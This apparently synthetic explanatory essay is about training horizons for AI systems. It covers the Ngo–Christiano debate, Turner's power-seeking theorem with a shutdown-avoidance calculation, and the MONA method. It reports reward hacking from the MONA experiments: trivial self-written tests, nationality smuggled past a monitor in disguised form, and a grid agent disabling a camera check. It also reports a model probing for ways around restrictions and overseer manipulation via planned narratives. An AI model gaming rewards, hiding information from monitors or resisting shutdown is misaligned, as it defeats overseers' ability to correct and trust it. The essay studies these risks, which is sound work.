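- METR's November 2026 finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding fits Christiano's distinction, since people could assess both kinds of work quickly.
- The shopping assistant learned to please its raters, as Ngo's concession implies, but the experiment didn't test which aim it would take to a new kind of task.

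None of these results settles the matter, because Ngo and Christiano disagree mainly about what a system will aim at, and METR measured what systems can do. A model might score philosophical arguments badly because it lacks the skill, whatever it is trying to achieve. A more direct test would be to train a system only on quick tasks with checkable results, then try it on slow tasks that are easy to check and on quick tasks that are hard to check, including some in which the rater can be fooled. Christiano calls these wide-open empirical questions. He puts the chance that systems generalise as intended, if people really try, between about 25% and 75%. Anyone who relies on the third premise, that no substitute will work, has to be much more pessimistic than that.

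### Do organisations that ignore the long run win?

Even if designers could train systems to pursue long-term benefits, the organisations that pay for the training might not want them to. Following Christiano, Clarke (2020) argues in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* that organisations will deploy systems that pursue easily measured stand-ins for what people care about, and that those that refuse, perhaps because they foresee the consequences, will do worse on their short-term objectives and lose influence to those that don't. Clarke's example is a police chief who knows that a crime-prediction system is biased but keeps it, because dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime and damage the chief's career.

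Clarke adds that the harm may be hard to recognise, because any measure clear enough to convince people can itself become a target and will then rise. Such cases can be unclear, including his own example. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah commented that people might, on reflection, prefer a biased system with less crime to biased officers with more crime, and Clarke accepted that this could sometimes be right.

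Ngo answers that the argument works only where an organisation's success depends on people who watch the measurements, not where it depends on reality. A company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises growth it can sustain, and a company that looks only at short-term customer retention loses its customers in the long term. The Facebook and YouTube experiments support his answer. Worse content increased activity at first, but within months or years it reduced the activity the companies wanted.

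Christiano replies that making money and surviving over the long term are easy to measure, and that companies benefit because these goals connect smoothly with short-term ones. If he is right, a company that neglects its own future loses out in the market, but the market doesn't protect goods that never appear in the company's accounts. A tutoring company would lose money if pupils cancelled their subscriptions after a year, but not if a former pupil misjudged a mortgage at thirty.

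The timing of the punishment matters too. Suppose one company neglects the long run and grows by 10% a year, while a more patient rival grows by 7%. After ten years, the first is 32% larger. To erase that lead, the punishment has to take away about a quarter of the company's business, and do so before the company has used its size to buy the rival or shape the rules. Ngo also allows for cases in which politicians decide an organisation's fate and look only at simple figures. A school whose funding depends on this year's test results is one such case, and would probably choose the tutor that drills.

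### Four kinds of limit

The obstacles to training for the long run fall into four groups according to what would remove them.

| Limit | Example | What would remove or ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Noise, errors that build up in value estimates, credit that fades with delay | Better methods and more computing |
| Data | A ten-year outcome that allows three corrections in thirty years | Old records, surrogates that stay accurate when training maximises them, transfer from shorter tasks |
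| Measurement | Whether a voter's choice will bring about the society he wants | New ways to assess the good, or systems that pursue goals nobody can score |
| Incentive | Harm to former users that costs the company nothing | Customers, owners or laws that make the company bear the cost |

Many goods face more than one of these limits. The June exam faces hardly any, because the marks arrive within months and schools care about them. The mortgage decision is limited by data, because it comes twenty years later, and by incentive, because no tutoring company gains from it. Measurement isn't much of a limit there, because an economist could score the decision quite well once someone had made it. It is hard to measure whether a pupil has come to enjoy thinking, and it would be no easier after twenty years.

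Better algorithms remove the first limit and ease the second, because a method that learns more from each outcome needs fewer outcomes. They can't make a ten-year outcome arrive sooner. They may help with measurement if they produce AI judges that people have good reason to trust. They don't change what a company is paid for, and they can make that limit worse, because a company with a better algorithm will also be better at raising the numbers it already tracks.

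## Would training over longer horizons be safer?

A longer horizon would correct some neglect of the long run, but it would also reward a system for setting up later gains, including by means its designers would reject. Suppose the fractions tutor could set the difficulty of the quiz. Choosing an easy quiz brings no immediate reward but raises the later score. Training reinforces that choice with γ at 1, whereas with γ at 0 the later score doesn't reinforce it. But with γ at 0, the tutor will also show answers instead of giving hints.

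The simulated recommender that shifted its users' tastes to win long-run engagement did something similar. Rohin Shah said in June 2026 that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most, not over years. He therefore expected models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-run goals.

A month later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that an internal model trained for long tasks kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models gave up. It also reported that the company had paused access to the model until it could monitor whole sequences of actions. The post doesn't separate the effect of longer training from that of greater ability.

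### Keeping options open

Turner and colleagues (2021) formalised the worry in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions make it best to keep many options open. Their result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward, and a discounted agent approaches this behaviour as γ nears 1.

A small example shows why the discount factor matters. An agent can let itself be switched off, which leaves it in one situation for ever. Or it can stay on, wait d steps, and then settle permanently in whichever of nine situations it likes best. Every situation, including "off" and each step of the wait, has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent knows. A single random reward averages 0.5 and the best of nine averages 0.9, so the chance that staying on is the better choice works out at

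½ + 0.4γᵈ

With γ = 0 the chance is 50%, so the agent has no general tendency to avoid shutdown. If the options are 100 steps away, the chance is still almost exactly 50% at γ = 0.9, but rises to 65% at γ = 0.99 and 86% at γ = 0.999. If they are one step away, the chance is 86% even at γ = 0.9. A short horizon therefore prevents the tendency to avoid shutdown only when the gains from avoiding it lie beyond that horizon.

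The theorem concerns the best policies for rewards chosen at random. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and training doesn't always find the best policy, so the theorem doesn't show how likely a real system is to resist shutdown.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods would have an incentive to escape human control. They also argue that safety tests would be either dangerous or uninformative, since the agent might behave well only while people were testing it. They propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to make them. The ban would not cover an agent with a short planning horizon.

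### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

A ban leaves open how to get useful work from systems that don't plan far ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that training should count only the immediate reward, while an overseer supplies the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Under each kind of training, the policy should choose the action a in situation s that makes the following quantity large:

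| Training | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(s, a) + expected value of [γr(s′, a′) + γ²r(s″, a″) + …] |
| MONA | r(s, a) + F(s, a) |

Here r is the reward for a single step, and F is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. F serves as a value function, except that training never uses later rewards to correct it.

For the tutor's first exercise, showing the answer earns 1 point and a hint earns half a point on average. If the overseer correctly forecasts that the hint will add a point to the quiz, the hint scores 1.5 and the tutor learns to give it. If the overseer forecasts a gain of only 0.4, the hint scores 0.9 and the tutor shows the answer. An ordinary learner would discover the mistake from the quiz scores. But this tutor learns to set an easy quiz only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

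MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets a high return in an undesired way that needs at least two steps working together. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the scheme, as long as the first step looks no better than an honest one. MONA doesn't prevent single undesired actions that score well, such as flattering a user.

The forecast can come from a person, another model, a prediction market or a research project, but not from observing what the action led to. If the overseer played out each attempt in the real environment and used the resulting return as F, MONA would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

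### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings. In the first two, the agents were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Both kinds of training used the same feedback in those settings and differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

The first setting used 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The agent wrote ten tests for each problem, and another model scored whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests and incorrect programs that passed them. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers trained ten agents with each method.

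David Lindner, one of the researchers, described a limit of this result in an interview with the podcast host Filan (2025). If the scoring model had scored only correctness, trivial tests would have received the same reward as thorough ones, and MONA would not have steered training towards either. Lindner thinks the scoring model also gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, as a person would. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

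In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

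The researchers ran each method five times. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and ordinary agents scored more because they had learned to pass on nationality in a disguised form. A monitoring model detected almost nothing, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both methods. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, but the MONA agents' scores did not.

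The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. The concealment therefore can't have come only from the monitor's penalty. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third setting was a 4×4 grid with two boxes and episodes of up to 50 steps. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected one going in. The agent could deliver both by disabling this check. The time penalty is at most half a point per episode, so a learner that counts rewards over the whole episode always gains from the second box. With a perfect forecast, MONA agents delivered one box, while agents that optimised over a long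 enough horizon learned to disable the check.

### When the overseer foresees poorly

The grid also shows the effect of poor foresight, which the researchers simulated by adding random errors to a perfect forecast. As the errors grew, agents that optimised one step at a time failed the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without the unwanted strategy, but designers of a real system wouldn't know which ones.

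Agents without a forecast also needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. But a bad forecast can be less safe than none. The agents without a forecast avoided the unwanted strategy better than agents whose forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA policy earns at least as much as an expert from every situation, provided F is the true value of the next situation if the expert took over from there. This is because the policy always takes the step that would earn the most if the expert did the rest. If F is instead the value under the best possible policy, MONA finds a best policy too. Both guarantees concern the specified reward, which may not be what the designers want.

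It isn't obvious how to improve the forecast. Simulated hindsight made the shopping assistant more honest. But when Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan setting, basing the forecast on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, the agent learned to influence the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Seeing outcomes helps an evaluator who would otherwise believe a false claim, but it also rewards whatever hidden steps produced those outcomes. Which danger is greater depends on whether a single answer or a series of actions is more likely to deceive the evaluator.

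All three settings are deliberately simple. The researchers also built an auction between two agents, but ordinary training led to the same behaviour as MONA there, so the auction couldn't test whether MONA helped. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the team had wanted realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, partly because language-model agents were too weak when the project began. He expected such demonstrations to be much easier by the time they spoke. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, because people could usually detect and correct reward hacking in them.

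### Is a forecast any safer than an outcome?

Richard Ngo had argued against short-horizon training in 2020, before anyone had tested MONA. One of his arguments is mathematical. Take any approval score M(s, a) that an overseer might give, and define the reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in the next situation)

For an ordinary learner with this reward, M is the optimal long-run value of each action, so the same policies are best under both kinds of training. If planning ahead helps an ordinary learner score well, it also helps the short-horizon learner choose actions the overseer will approve of.

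Shah accepts the equivalence but doubts its importance. Designers normally write simple rewards, such as a point for each berry collected, rather than deriving them from approval scores. A small error in such a reward can make a disastrous plan score well, whereas a person who sees the plan's first step will probably disapprove of it. Ngo answers that an overseer who wants berries will approve of whatever seems likely to produce them, including gaining more power. Shah and Ngo disagree largely about whether people can judge actions without predicting the results. Shah thinks people often can, by habit and rule of thumb, and that an overseer with AI assistance could stay ahead of the agent. The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own training.

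Ngo's second argument concerns manipulation. A system might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to win the overseer over to its side by the end. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, is persuaded by the imagined version, and approves the paragraph. An overseer who can't imagine the book in that much detail can't be manipulated this way, but also can't reward a good plan that depends on such details.

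Lindner concedes to Filan that a manipulative policy could be the best one even under MONA. He thinks training is unlikely to find it, because each step towards it would have to look better than the honest alternative. Filan says the danger arises when an overseer can foresee a plan's good result but not the objectionable way it comes about. An overseer who foresees both, or neither, won't reward the plan. Lindner thinks such partial foresight is rare when a person thinks the plan through, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it, since some traders would foresee the high score and bet on it without explaining why.

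### The price of not waiting

Short-horizon training also gives up useful information. When an agent sends an email, ordinary training can reinforce or discourage that action based on the reply. A MONA overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. Ngo considers this a severe handicap. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016, could be rewarded based only on who won. An overseer who had to assess every move would have needed to understand the strategies in advance.

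Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn AlphaGo's most famous move, which surprised the experts. Filan, who follows computer Go, points out that the experts took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner similarly defends MONA by saying that he often recognises good research proposals he wouldn't have thought of, so he expects that his approval could train an agent to do better research than he does. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

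Shah also replies that nobody can wait a century to score an action, so someone has to forecast its distant effects anyway. Ngo had already accepted this for plans that last years or decades. The handicap therefore applies mainly to effects that arrive within minutes or months. Both kinds of training depend on a forecast for the mortgage decision at age thirty, but MONA discards evidence that ordinary training could use for the June exam.

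A company may be reluctant to discard that evidence if its rivals use it. Ngo mentions a compromise in which the overseer waits until the whole attempt is finished and then scores each action separately. This brings back the evidence, but also much of the incentive to manipulate what the overseer sees.

### Long aims from short episodes

Training a policy over a short horizon doesn't guarantee that it will look only a short way ahead, as the hopping robot and the experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed. Ngo and Shah agree, and Farquhar and colleagues offer no such guarantee.

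Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, argues that short episodes can also make goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, if designers use those episodes to teach long-term optimisation. That concern applies to MONA because a far-sighted overseer rewards actions for serving distant ends, and the system might come to pursue those ends itself.

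MONA's defenders can reply that it at least removes a reward for acting on those aims. In one grid experiment, the researchers started with a policy that always disabled the check, and MONA trained it to stop doing so. That worked because the unwanted behaviour occurred in training and scored worse than the alternative. If a policy had acquired distant aims but took only approved steps, there would be no unwanted behaviour for training to correct.

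### Slow harms

Lindner describes ordinary RLHF, which trains on single responses, as already close to MONA. For an agent, he imagines judging its approach after an hour instead of its finished work after a day. If the overseer doesn't foresee a slow harm, such as loneliness that builds up over months, MONA leaves it uncorrected, as RLHF does.

Extending the reward to cover those months would help only if the reward measured the harm. Designers could instead keep the training horizon short, study users for months, and then give the overseer new instructions. Ngo thinks a system has little chance to learn to fool this kind of slow feedback.

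Lindner would choose the longest step within which the system could neither do catastrophic damage nor set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For a companion chatbot, every length carries one of two risks. If training scores each reply separately, the reward doesn't depend on whether users lose touch with their friends over the month. If training scores how satisfied users are after a month, the chatbot can raise its score either by helping them keep those friendships or by making them depend on it.
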